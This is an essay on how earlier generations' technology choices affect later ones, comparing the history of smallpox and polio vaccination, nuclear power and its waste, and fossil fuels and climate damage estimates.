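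Vaccination had a risk of its own, however. Doctors kept the vaccine going by passing it from one person's arm to the next. *Variole, retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination* (Fressoz, 2025) describes how doctors in France used abandoned children as a living supply. Parents feared that their own children would catch syphilis from them. In 1803 the official vaccine committee announced that vaccination was always free of danger. French doctors mostly went on vaccinating from arm to arm until the 1880s, when they switched to growing the vaccine on calves. Doctors in Naples had made the change decades earlier, after seeing patients catch diseases from the vaccine. Doctors could easily have measured this risk, but it lasted for most of a century in France, partly because officials had declared that it did not exist.

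### The Cutter accident

The best-known vaccine disaster followed one of the largest medical trials ever held. In 1954, about 1.8 million American children took part in a trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which was made from virus killed with formaldehyde. The trial showed that the vaccine was safe and effective. The US government licensed it on 12 April 1955, within hours of hearing the results.

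Some of the vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, still contained live virus. By the usual estimate, it gave about 40,000 children a mild form of polio. Around 200 people suffered some paralysis and ten died, including relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

The trial had not tested the vaccine that Cutter sold. During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each checked every batch. After licensing, the government relied mainly on the companies' own records. Cutter had found live virus in several batches and thrown them away, but it didn't have to report them, so nobody outside the company knew that its process was unreliable.

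Officials could still stop the vaccinations. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, just over two weeks after it was licensed, and in May the government suspended the whole programme while inspectors checked the factories. The government then required better filtering and more sensitive tests, and set up a larger agency to regulate vaccines. Annual polio cases in the United States fell from almost 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957.

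A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay damages. Fear of such lawsuits eventually drove many companies out of vaccine production. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines.

### Eradication

Smallpox killed more than 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Berche's *Vie et mort de la variole, de l'Antiquité au monkeypox* (2024). The virus has no animal host, so it could not survive once people stopped passing it to one another. Not everyone had to be vaccinated. If each case infects five others in a population with no immunity, smallpox dies out once more than four in five people are immune. Bernoulli and Blower give estimates from 3.5 to 12 new infections per case, so between 71% and 92% of people had to be immune.

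The World Health Organization began its final campaign against smallpox in 1967. Its teams vaccinated widely, then traced each remaining outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Eriksen (2013), in *Cure or Protection*, found that for most of the eighteenth century inoculators wanted only to bring people safely through a disease they thought unavoidable. Eradication, the greatest benefit to later generations, was therefore not among the benefits for which Boylston's patients accepted the risk.

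Vaccines against other diseases have added to that benefit. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that vaccination against fourteen diseases had saved 154 million lives since 1974, 146 million of them children under five. Measles vaccination accounted for about 60% of the total, which excludes smallpox. The estimate depends on a model of how many people would have died without vaccines, which nobody can observe. But even if the model overstated the benefit tenfold, the benefit would still be far larger than the known harm. Surveys find that large majorities in most countries approve of childhood vaccination.

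Later people also inherited the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. Official stocks remain in the United States and Russia, and WHO member states have repeatedly put off destroying them because some scientists still want them for research. The Soviet Union produced smallpox by the ton, according to a former senior official in its weapons programme.

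Most people born since about 1980 have no immunity to smallpox, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. This was sensible because the old vaccine killed one or two people in every million who received it for the first time. But eradication has made smallpox a more dangerous weapon than it was when most adults were immune. A new outbreak could be terrible, though governments hold large stocks of vaccine and could expect to control it. Even with that risk, people are far better off without immunity to a disease nobody catches than they would be if they had to survive it.

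### Why the risk was easier to justify

Boylston's patients were already in danger from smallpox, and inoculation replaced that danger with a smaller one. He could also stop if it went badly. If inoculation had killed 20% of his patients instead of 2%, Boston would have lost about 56 people. That would have been dreadful, but other towns would have learned not to copy it, and no town would have had to risk its whole population to find out.

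Vaccination is therefore a poor precedent for taking a large new risk with everyone at once. It supports the narrower claim that people did well to accept a risk they had measured on a few patients to escape a known and larger one. People disagree about whether frontier AI can be tested that way.

Mass production weakened this protection, because one hidden fault could reach millions of people. Between 1955 and 1963, tens of millions of Americans may have received polio vaccine containing SV40, a monkey virus unknown when the vaccine went on sale. Long-term studies have found no clear rise in cancer among them. This outcome was partly luck, because a trial lasting a year or so would not have detected a cancer that took twenty years to appear.

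The early testers also often chose people who could not easily refuse. In 1721, six condemned prisoners in London agreed to inoculation in exchange for their lives, and testers then inoculated orphans. James Lind Library's *William Watson's use of controlled clinical experiments in 1767* describes trials on children in an institution whose governors had ordered inoculation for everyone not already immune. Planters had thousands of enslaved people inoculated from 1756, when hardly anyone in Paris had dared to try it.

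Young children faced most of the risk and could not consent to it, but that doesn't make every such decision wrong. A child in 1760 was in danger from smallpox whatever the parents did, and on Bernoulli's figures about one in thirteen would die of it. A parent who accepted a 1 in 200 risk to avoid that was acting for the child. It is much harder to argue that the foundlings whom French doctors used to supply vaccine benefited, because after their own vaccination they bore the remaining risks and discomforts for other people's sake.

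A vaccine that is worth its risk to children can stop being worth it as the disease disappears. The oral polio vaccine, which contains weakened live virus, very rarely causes polio. By the 1980s, almost everyone who caught polio in the United States caught it from the vaccine, about eight people a year. The country did not switch completely to the injected vaccine, which cannot cause polio when properly made, until 2000.

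## What did nuclear power pass on, and what did holding back from it cost?

Governments chose nuclear power far more deliberately than anyone chose steam. The technology grew out of the wartime bomb programme, and governments paid for most of the early research, licensed the plants and often owned them. A reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine much as in a coal plant. The first reactor to supply a public grid started up in the Soviet Union in 1954. Reactors now produce about a tenth of the world's electricity.

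Boylston's patients accepted a risk to escape a larger one. People who used nuclear power in 1975 got the electricity, but part of the danger fell on people who lived near the plants, and part will fall on people who live thousands of years from now. Optimists still count nuclear power as a success, mainly because much of that electricity would otherwise have come from coal.

### Lives saved by burning less coal

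In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that without nuclear power, companies would have burned coal in place of each reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity and gas in place of the others. Coal made up about 95% of this assumed replacement worldwide.

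They then multiplied the electricity by the number of deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (TWh). A large reactor produces about eight TWh a year. Coal caused 28.7 deaths per TWh, mostly through air pollution, while gas caused 2.8 and nuclear power 0.07. Replacing one TWh of nuclear electricity with their mix of coal and gas would have caused about 27 more deaths.

The death rate for coal could be four times too high or too low, so the total might be anything from under half a million to over seven million. The choice of replacement matters even more, because the total would be only about a tenth as large if gas had replaced every reactor. Kharecha and Hansen think that unlikely, because most reactors date from before 1990 and suitable gas plants became available only in the early 1990s. This is a good argument against assuming gas, but countries with fewer reactors might also have built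 more dams, burned more oil or used less electricity. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out non-fatal illness and climate damage, and it uses European death rates although coal plants in poorer countries are often dirtier.

More recent figures from Our World in Data are about 25 deaths per TWh for coal, 18 for oil, just under 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, making nuclear about as safe as wind and solar. Kharecha and Hansen also calculated that reactors avoided 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, though hardly anyone in the 1960s was building them for that purpose. Fossil fuels emitted about 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the same years, so the total would have been nearly 8% higher without reactors.

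### Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a badly run test, and the fire released radioactive material for about nine days. Officials waited 36 hours before telling local people. Many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually cure.

Estimates of the death toll range from 43 to tens of thousands. The lowest comes from the United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, which counted only deaths it could firmly attribute to radiation. The World Health Organization (WHO) published two projections. A team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis made another for all of Europe, and the scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner made one for the world.

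| Source | Deaths | People included |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | 43 | Plant staff, emergency workers and thyroid cancer patients, up to 2006 |
| WHO | Up to 4,000 | The 600,000 or so most exposed people, over their lifetimes |
| WHO | Up to 9,000 | The same people and several million others in contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine |
| Cardis | About 16,000 | Everyone in Europe, up to 2065 |
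| Fairlie and Sumner | 30,000–60,000 | Everyone in the world |

The projections assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. A dose of one sievert, enough to make someone ill, adds about five percentage points to their chance of dying of cancer. A thousandth of that dose, which is less than most people receive from natural sources each year, would add a 1 in 20,000 chance. If 500 million people each received the smaller dose, 25,000 would die as a result. But about 100 million of them would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra deaths.

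Some scientists think the body can repair the damage from such low doses, in which case most of the projected deaths will not happen. Kharecha and Hansen see the lack of observed deaths as support for this view, but it is weak support because the deaths would be undetectable even if they occurred.

Nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, whichever estimate of Chernobyl's death toll is right. The world had generated roughly 97,000 TWh of nuclear electricity by 2021. If Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, that adds about 0.6 deaths per TWh, which is twenty times the usual figure for nuclear power but only a fortieth of the figure for coal.

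Chernobyl also left later generations with a great deal of work. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the clean-up took more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion. Belarus spent 22% of its national budget dealing with the consequences in 1991. Britain restricted sales of sheep from contaminated hills, in some places until 2012. Engineers have had to cover the ruined reactor twice, and in February 2025 a drone damaged the newer shelter during Russia's war against Ukraine.

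At Fukushima in Japan, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of three reactors in 2011, and their cores melted. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation and about 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the hardship that followed the disaster. Many of those 2,300 were elderly people who had to leave their homes or hospitals. Some researchers have since concluded that officials should have moved far fewer people, but the officials had to decide before they knew how much radiation would escape.

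### Burying the waste

Spent fuel is most dangerous when it first leaves a reactor, and operators keep it under water for years while it cools. After about 600 years most of the intensely radioactive material has decayed. Plutonium and some other elements last much longer, and half of the plutonium-239 in today's waste will still be there in 24,000 years.

Finland has come closest to disposing of this fuel permanently. On 22 October 2026 its government licensed Onkalo, a repository on the island of Olkiluoto. Onkalo is the world's first spent-fuel repository to receive an operating licence, which came 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

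The design relies on several barriers. Posiva, the company that built Onkalo, will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The iron gives each canister strength, and the copper resists corrosion. Workers will pack clay around the canisters, which will swell when wet, closing gaps and slowing the movement of water. The surrounding rock is 1.9 billion years old. The repository is meant to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should still hold back most of the material. Nobody will need to guard the site or run pumps after it closes.

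Burial of used fuel at Finland's Onkalo repository has not started. Joule Post expects it to begin in the first half of 2027, but the operator, Posiva, has given no date, and the regulator must still inspect the facility. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Onkalo will take about 3,300 canisters, at up to 60 a year, and will operate until the 2120s. The tunnels will then be closed, mostly by people who have not been born yet, and the state will take over responsibility for the fuel.

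Nobody can test for 100,000 years whether buried nuclear waste will stay in place, so engineers rely on laboratory experiments and natural examples. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium ore sustained its own nuclear reactions about two billion years ago, and much of the resulting waste barely moved. But some Swedish researchers argue that the copper canisters meant to hold the waste will corrode faster underground than their designers assume. Sweden has nevertheless begun building a repository that relies on them. The United States has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel and no permanent place to put it.

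### The parcel on the bus

In 1978, when no country had anywhere to bury such waste, the philosophers Richard and Val Routley published the best-known moral argument against leaving it behind. They imagined a crowded bus on a very long journey, with passengers getting on and off. Early in the trip, someone sends a parcel of poisonous, explosive gas to a distant stop, knowing that the container is thin and will probably not last the journey. The sender's excuses are that it might not leak, that the business needs the money, and that the passengers are somebody else's responsibility. Hardly anyone would accept these excuses, and the Routleys thought the same excuses were no better when the people at risk were future people.

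The argument has four premises:

1. It is wrong to put other people in serious danger for one's own benefit without their consent.
2. Nuclear waste puts later people in serious danger.
3. Those people cannot consent, and the benefits go mostly to the people who use the electricity.
4. It makes no moral difference that the people in danger will live much later.

The second premise is weaker now than it was in 1978, because Onkalo's canisters are much better than the container in the bus analogy. This does not fully excuse the people who built reactors before anyone had designed such canisters. In 1976, official advisers in Britain warned against a large reactor programme until someone had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the waste could be contained. Judged by what was known at the time, the early builders were producing waste in the hope that someone would later find a way to contain it.

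*Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics* (Ekeli, 2004) argued that people's responsibility to later generations is limited because they cannot foresee much of what their actions will do. This argument applies less well to nuclear waste than to most technologies, because although physicists cannot know who will live above buried plutonium, they do know how fast it decays.

Another reply is that later generations gain too. People born in 2000 inherited power stations, scientific knowledge and the wealth that cheap electricity helped to create. This is a good reply for the next few generations, but much less convincing for people in the year 50,000, who will still have the waste and may have no use for anything else they inherit. Céline Kermisch and Behnam Taebi write in the Belfer Center's *Special Issue* on sustainability and nuclear power that choices about waste can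 also set one future generation's interests against another's, as well as against those of people alive now.

The most serious objection is that the alternative was coal. If the bus would otherwise run on a fuel whose fumes kill passengers on every trip, someone who replaces the fuel but adds the parcel may leave the passengers better off. Coal also leaves a dangerous parcel, since the arsenic and mercury in its ash never decay. The Routleys rejected this framing. They considered the claims that poor people need nuclear power and that the lights would go out without it, and replied that societies could use less energy and develop other sources.

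The Routleys were right that coal and uranium were not the only options. But solar panels were extremely expensive in 1978, and many countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal. Their case is stronger today, when wind and solar power are cheap, although these leave waste too. *The Moral Imperative of Green Nuclear Energy* notes that lithium batteries contain toxic materials and that no system exists for recycling them in the quantities that large-scale storage would require.

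Even if the electricity was worth the waste, the people who used it may owe something to those who inherit the waste. Taebi argues that the duty not to harm later people is stronger than any duty to make them richer. He has also examined separating out the longest-lived elements and breaking them down in reactors, which could shorten the time the waste stays dangerous to between several hundred and a few thousand years. This would put more of the cost and risk on people alive now, partly because separated plutonium is easier to steal.

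The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette is more doubtful about burial. In *Environmental Risk and the Iron Triangle* (2015), she accused the government, industry and consultants behind the proposed American repository at Yucca Mountain of ignoring scientific uncertainty and ethical problems. Elsewhere she has argued for storing waste where people can monitor and retrieve it. Later generations could then correct mistakes, but only if they stay organized and wealthy enough to look after the waste. Burial frees them from that task but makes mistakes harder to fix.

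Leaving the waste in temporary stores because nobody can agree is harder to defend than either plan. *Protecting future generations* uses "intergenerational buck-passing" to describe how each generation can push burdens onto the next, and gives nuclear protection as an example.

### Restraint also has heirs

Optimists can reply that people who decide not to use a technology also leave something to their descendants. If they burn coal instead, they leave smoke and carbon dioxide. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen called the use of precaution against civil nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* makes a milder version of this argument.

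Makarin, Qian and Wang estimated how many years of life were lost because countries built fewer nuclear reactors after Chernobyl. They found that the average country with nuclear power added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before. They multiplied this by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors. Satellite data from after 2000 showed that air pollution in the nearest city fell when a nuclear plant opened, and they calculated that each additional plant would save about 816,000 years of life. They therefore put the worldwide loss from the missing reactors at about 318 million years of life. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) presented the result as Chernobyl's deadly legacy of air pollution.

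The 318 million figure is much less reliable than it looks because it assumes that reactor building would have continued at its earlier pace. Reactors take years to build, so if Chernobyl had only discouraged new construction, growth in the number of operating reactors should not have slowed for several years. Makarin and colleagues found that it slowed immediately. Most of that early slowdown must have come from decisions made before the accident, when costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected. No American utility had ordered a new reactor since 1978. This is consistent with the title of Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Worldwide capacity also kept growing after the accident, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

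The number of missing reactors also depends on the method. When Makarin and colleagues allowed for differences in national income, the estimated fall more than doubled, which would imply about 880 missing reactors, twice as many as the world has now. They also multiplied the pollution benefit per plant by a number of reactors, which probably makes the total benefit too high because many plants have several reactors. They warn readers not to take the total literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry may have avoided.

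Some of their other findings are more reliable. After Chernobyl, donations to American politicians from fossil fuel companies rose relative to those from other firms, and members of the British Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power more often. Holding back was therefore partly a political win for nuclear power's competitors as well as a response to public fear. Reactors in democracies also became older on average than if newer ones had replaced them. Since older designs have more accidents, holding back may have made the remaining industry more dangerous.

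### Germany's phase-out

Germany offers a better test because it closed reactors that were already working. After Fukushima, the government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 and set dates for closing the rest. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) summarises a study of the effects by Deschenes, Stephen Jarvis and Akshaya Jha. They used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a model that predicts how much electricity each power plant produces every hour, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid. They then ran the model with the reactors closed and with them open.

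Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The extra coal cost Germans between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. An earlier version of the study, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from 1,100 additional deaths. This implies a value of nearly $8 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total.

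The model depends on an assumption about what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors. Under a 2002 law, some of the oldest were due to close within a few years anyway, but in 2010 the government extended their lives. The phase-out may also have increased political support for wind and solar power. If so, Germany would have built less of both if it had kept its reactors, and the true cost of closing them was smaller than the model's estimate.

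Deschenes acknowledges that the benefits of closing reactors, including fewer accidents and less waste, are hard to measure. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gives a rough rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of such an accident each year. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, an accident would have to do nearly €4 trillion of damage, about 25 times the roughly €150 billion that the Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost. Someone could still defend the phase-out by arguing that German reactors were unusually dangerous or that an accident near a large city would be far worse, but those differences would have to be large enough to make up that factor of 25.

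Germans supported the policy anyway, with 81% approving of it in a 2015 survey cited by Deschenes. In April 2023, when the last three reactors closed during an energy crisis, 59% of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought closing them was wrong. The questions were different, but the change suggests that approval of a past choice can depend on gas prices at the time people are asked.

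### Why the verdict is still disputed

American support for nuclear power has also shifted, falling from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016 and returning to about 61% by 2025, according to Gallup. Ukraine inherited Chernobyl, and huge numbers of Ukrainians protested against nuclear power in 1989. Yet by 2016 reactors supplied more than half of the country's electricity, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reported, partly because Ukraine was poor and short of coal. People may rely on a technology because they have few alternatives, without being glad that an earlier generation chose it.

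If the only alternative was coal, nuclear power was clearly a good choice for the people who have lived with it so far. The case is less clear if countries could instead have used energy more efficiently, or waited to build large numbers of reactors until they had somewhere to put the waste. The benefits are also easier to measure than the worst risks. Kharecha and Hansen left out the chance that civil programmes help countries build nuclear weapons, because nobody can put a reliable number on it. The waste will also be dangerous for far longer than people have kept records.

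Safety rules also complicate the optimists' case. Nuclear power achieved its low death rate under strict regulation. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a strong containment building kept almost all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building. Safety rules prevented deaths, but they also made reactors slower and more expensive to build, which left more coal plants running. Optimists who praise the safety record and blame regulation for the slowdown need to show which rules countries could have dropped without causing more accidents.

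## What did fossil fuels pass on to later generations?

Burning coal drove the mills and locomotives that helped make later generations rich, and it released the carbon dioxide that is now warming their climate. Fossil fuels are the hardest of the four histories for optimists because the benefit and the damage came from the same act. A more careful company could have made polio vaccine without live virus, and factory owners could have filtered some of the soot out of their smoke. But coal turns into carbon dioxide when it burns, so for most of this history nobody could have got the energy without releasing the gas.

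British mines produced 8.9 million tons of coal in 1775 and 102.3 million in 1865, according to Missemer (2013). The world now burns more than eight billion tonnes a year, and coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of its energy.

### Why the harm arrives late

Soot settles out of the air within days or weeks, but carbon dioxide builds up. Oceans and plants absorb slightly more than half of what people emit each year, and the rest stays in the air. Between 15% and 40% of each tonne emitted will still be there in a thousand years. By 2025 the concentration had reached 426.8 parts per million, 53% higher than in 1750, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency.

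Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted so far. Each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. In 2021 Carbon Brief, a British climate website, put the total since 1850 at around 2,500 billion tonnes, including emissions from clearing forests. That would account for about 1.1°C.

In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) also counted methane and other influences, and found that people had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025. They estimated that this human-caused warming was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. Natural swings push single years above or below the trend, and the first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, according to WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026).

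Sulphur pollution from coal and ships reflects sunlight, so the smoke that shortened lives in Manchester also offset some of the warming. Part of the recent warming comes from losing that cooling effect as countries clean up their power stations and shipping.

People who burn fossil fuels get the benefit right away, but some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. If everyone stopped emitting it tomorrow, the temperature would probably stop rising fairly soon but stay high for centuries. The planet would tend to cool as carbon dioxide slowly left the air, and to warm as the oceans caught up with the heat already added, and these effects would roughly cancel out. Sea level would keep rising for much longer, because deep water and ice sheets respond slowly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, expects a rise of two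 to three metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C.

Later generations cannot bring back an extinct species, and an ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow. But very few researchers expect warming to cause human extinction, and humanity as a whole could probably recover from it.

### What warming costs

Economists disagree enormously about the size of the damage. The low estimates come from models such as DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. Its latest version implies that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 3.1%. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares this with a formula fitted to 69 published estimates:

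loss (as a percentage of output) = 0.45T + 0.082T², where T is the warming in °C

At 3°C the loss comes to 2.1%. On figures like these, warming costs the world about a year's economic growth.

The results depend heavily on whether heat lowers output once or keeps slowing its growth. Another formula in the same paper implies that 3°C of warming would cut annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points, which after 75 years would leave output more than a third lower than it would otherwise have been. The evidence points to something between a one-time loss and a permanent slowdown in growth. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes work by Ishan Nath and colleagues, who found that an unusually hot year can lower a country's output for years afterwards. They traced part of this to the extra warmth, some of which lingers.

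*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024), which a leading economics journal published in 2026, reached a far higher figure. Most earlier studies compared countries with one another to test whether a country does worse in unusually hot years. Those studies imply that a permanent rise of 1°C reduces output by 1% to 3%. But this method cannot detect harm that affects every country at once. If a heatwave keeps a fifth of the customers away from every shop in a street, comparing one shop with another will show no effect.

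Bilal and Känzig used the average temperature of the whole planet to estimate how warming affects economic output. This temperature varies around its trend because of volcanoes, solar cycles and El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. They isolated the unexpected changes and tracked world output over the following ten years. In data from 173 countries since 1960, an unexpected rise, scaled up to 1°C, lowered output per person by 14% after six years, with a margin of error from 6% to 22%. Because that extra warmth partly fades, they estimated a larger loss, over 20%, from a permanent 1°C rise. Storms, droughts and other extremes explained about half of the effect.

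In their model, 3°C of warming by 2100 makes output per person 53% lower than it would be with no warming after 2024, with a margin of error from 29% to 77%. They put the social cost of carbon, the total damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, at over $1,200, compared with $66 in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* by Nordhaus and Lint Barrage.

Bilal and Känzig have only one global temperature for each year, and its past fluctuations were far smaller than the warming they want to predict. Critics add that the results vary between periods and depend on how El Niño is treated, since it changes rainfall as well as temperature. Bilal and Känzig found similar results without El Niño. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research centre, accepts that the older studies may miss shared damage, but notes that a single global figure doesn't show who suffers the damage.

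Another well-known estimate no longer stands. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Leonie Wenz and Anders Levermann wrote in *Nature* that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income by 2049. Other researchers then traced much of the long-run damage the study projected to faulty data from Uzbekistan. Without those data, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic showed that the study had treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence, so its results looked more certain than they were.

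The three researchers retracted the study in December 2025, according to a statement from their Potsdam institute, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (PIK, 2025). They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. Their corrected version gives a loss of 17% by mid-century, with more uncertainty. The episode embarrassed central bankers, who had just used the original estimate to update their climate scenarios, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* recounts.

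| Estimate | Projected loss | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to 69 estimates | 2.1% of output at 3°C | In use |
| DICE | 3.1% of output at 3°C | In use |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% of output per person by 2100, if warming reaches 3°C | Published in 2026, disputed |
| Kotz, Wenz and Levermann | 19% of income by 2049 | Retracted in 2025 |

A survey described in The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* found that most economists still expect large damages and think acting costs less than not acting. Economic output is also a poor measure of some losses. When a subsistence farmer dies in a flood, world output falls by only the few hundred dollars' worth of food he grew each year.

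None of these estimates shows that people today are poorer than their ancestors. World income per person has roughly tripled since 1960, though Bilal and Känzig calculate that it would be over 20% higher today without the warming since then. If income would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year and so triple by 2100, a 53% loss would still leave people then about 40% richer than people today. A 77% loss, the worst end of the range, would leave them poorer than people today.

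### What people knew, and when

People are not usually to blame for harm they could not have foreseen. Excusable ignorance is therefore a possible defense of earlier generations, but its strength depends on when they acted.

The Victorians worried that coal would run out and that their descendants would suffer for it. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain could not keep up its growth on a fixed stock of coal, and that selling it so freely made the British "spendthrifts of our capital". He saw a choice between "brief greatness and longer continued mediocrity". He rejected limits on mining and thought an export duty would look like bad faith after Britain had preached free trade. He proposed using the taxes on inheritances to pay off the National Debt of nearly £800 million, so that lower taxes would compensate later Britons for more expensive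 coal.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a Member of Parliament, took up the idea in the House of Commons, according to socialscience.international's *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons*. But others disagreed about what posterity would want. A writer in The Spectator argued in April 1866 that later people would be better off if Britain burned its coal in one century rather than ten, because only an enormously rich country could burn it so fast. Another article there, in May, suggested that posterity would be more grateful for longer and better lives than for a smaller debt, which was good advice when few towns had proper sewers.

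Britain paid off part of its debt before 1914, but the First World War then increased it about elevenfold. Jevons felt a duty to prepare later generations for a coal shortage, but the shortage never arrived, because the country turned to oil, gas and imported fuel. Official figures collected in *Historical wealth accounts for Britain* (McLaughlin, Hanley and colleagues, 2013) imply that miners have dug up only about 12% of the coal that a Royal Commission counted in 1905.

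In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide traps heat. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount of it in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius, about twice today's best estimate. He expected this to take many centuries, and later wrote that it would bring better weather and bigger harvests to cold countries.

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, concluded in 1938 that the warming had begun. Temperature records he had collected from around the world showed a rise of about 0.005°C a year over the previous half-century, and he calculated that carbon dioxide could explain more than half of it. He expected the warming to benefit people by helping northern farmers and keeping the glaciers from returning. Most meteorologists doubted that carbon dioxide was the cause.

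In 1965, scientific advisers told US President Lyndon Johnson that burning fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000, and that the changes could be harmful. The only remedy they discussed was making the planet reflect more sunlight, for example by scattering pale particles over the sea, and they did not propose burning less fuel.

Some oil companies also knew that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined global warming projections that Exxon's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. The projections averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, and between 63% and 83% of them matched what later happened. The company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science for years. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone, and its scientists did publish some of this work. Governments also had the main findings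 by 1990, when the IPCC produced its first report.

The table compares these dates with the world's emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2025.

| Year | State of knowledge | Rough share of emissions still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius predicts warming and welcomes it | 98% |
| 1938 | Callendar detects warming and welcomes it | 90% |
| 1965 | Advisers warn the American president of possible harm | 80% |
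| 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first report | More than half |

Ignorance is a good excuse for almost everyone who burned coal before 1938, but they produced only about a tenth of total emissions. It is still a fairly good excuse for the next generation, because one engineer's disputed calculation in 1938 was not much of a warning, and he thought the effects would be pleasant. After 1965, it depends on who is making the excuse. A family heating its house in 1970 had no reason to know about the 1965 report to the president, but the government that received the report could have paid for more research and favoured cleaner fuels while it waited for the results.

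Since 1990, governments and energy companies have needed another defence, for example that alternatives cost too much or that poor countries needed cheap power. These arguments are serious for a country like India, where hundreds of millions of people had no electricity. They are weaker for rich countries, which already had nuclear power and could have made much more efficient cars and houses.

Even if nobody in 1850 did anything blameworthy by burning coal, that doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith is not a thief, but still has to return it to the owner. Similarly, people who inherited wealth from coal may owe something to people who inherited the damage.

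### Does the inherited wealth pay for the damage?

Optimists can reply that later people have already been compensated with railways, schools and knowledge. To test this, economists treat everything useful that one generation leaves to the next as capital, including machines, skills, minerals and a stable climate. Under weak sustainability, a generation may run down one kind of capital if it builds up enough of another. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick worked out that a country can keep its consumption from falling if it invests all the profit from using up its minerals. A family would be doing something similar if it sold the gravel under its field and spent the money on training the children as electricians.

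Strong sustainability is stricter, because its supporters think some natural capital has no substitute. A family that poisons its only well cannot make up for it by building a larger barn. On this view, each generation must pass on certain things intact, and a stable climate is an obvious candidate.

McLaughlin and colleagues applied the weak test to Britain from 1760 to 2000. They calculated its genuine savings, which are roughly:

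investment in buildings, machines and overseas assets + public spending on education − the value of minerals used up

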